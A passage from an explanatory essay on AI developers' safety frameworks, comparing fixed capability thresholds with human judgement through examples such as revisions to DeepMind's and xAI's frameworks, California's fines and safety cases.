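The study's comparison of successive versions is more direct evidence of whether rules last. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example in its threshold for AI research. Version 3.0 removed that figure and replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's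 cybersecurity thresholds, and the final framework of August left them out.

Stelling and colleagues caution that such changes may reflect learning, or may affect only what a company discloses. xAI's thresholds were only a draft, so the company didn't break a rule in force. Even so, the episode supports both sides, because it shows why outsiders want specific limits and how little a limit achieves if the company can remove it when a model gets close. Supporters of rules could answer that a change should never apply to a model already in testing. Heron's developer could then lower its approve cutoff from 9 to 7 for later models, but not for Heron.

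The law could make rules harder to ignore. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to follow their rules, but also to write vague ones that are hard to break.

A developer could instead rely on judgement but make the decision-makers write out a full safety case. Critics could then challenge each step of the argument, which is hard to do with an executive's overall impression. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that this method, designed for mature technologies, suits AI, which changes so quickly. A safety case can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, so a well-written one might create false confidence.

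Better evidence on this disagreement would be fairly easy to collect. Auditors could compare past releases with the rules in force when testing began, and count how often companies made exceptions or changed the rules before release. Researchers could also give two groups of experienced reviewers the same file on a borderline model and tell only one group that a rival was about to launch. If that group approved the model much more often, the case for a fixed rule would be stronger. Similar verdicts from both groups would strengthen the case for judgement, provided they later proved more accurate than the rule's.
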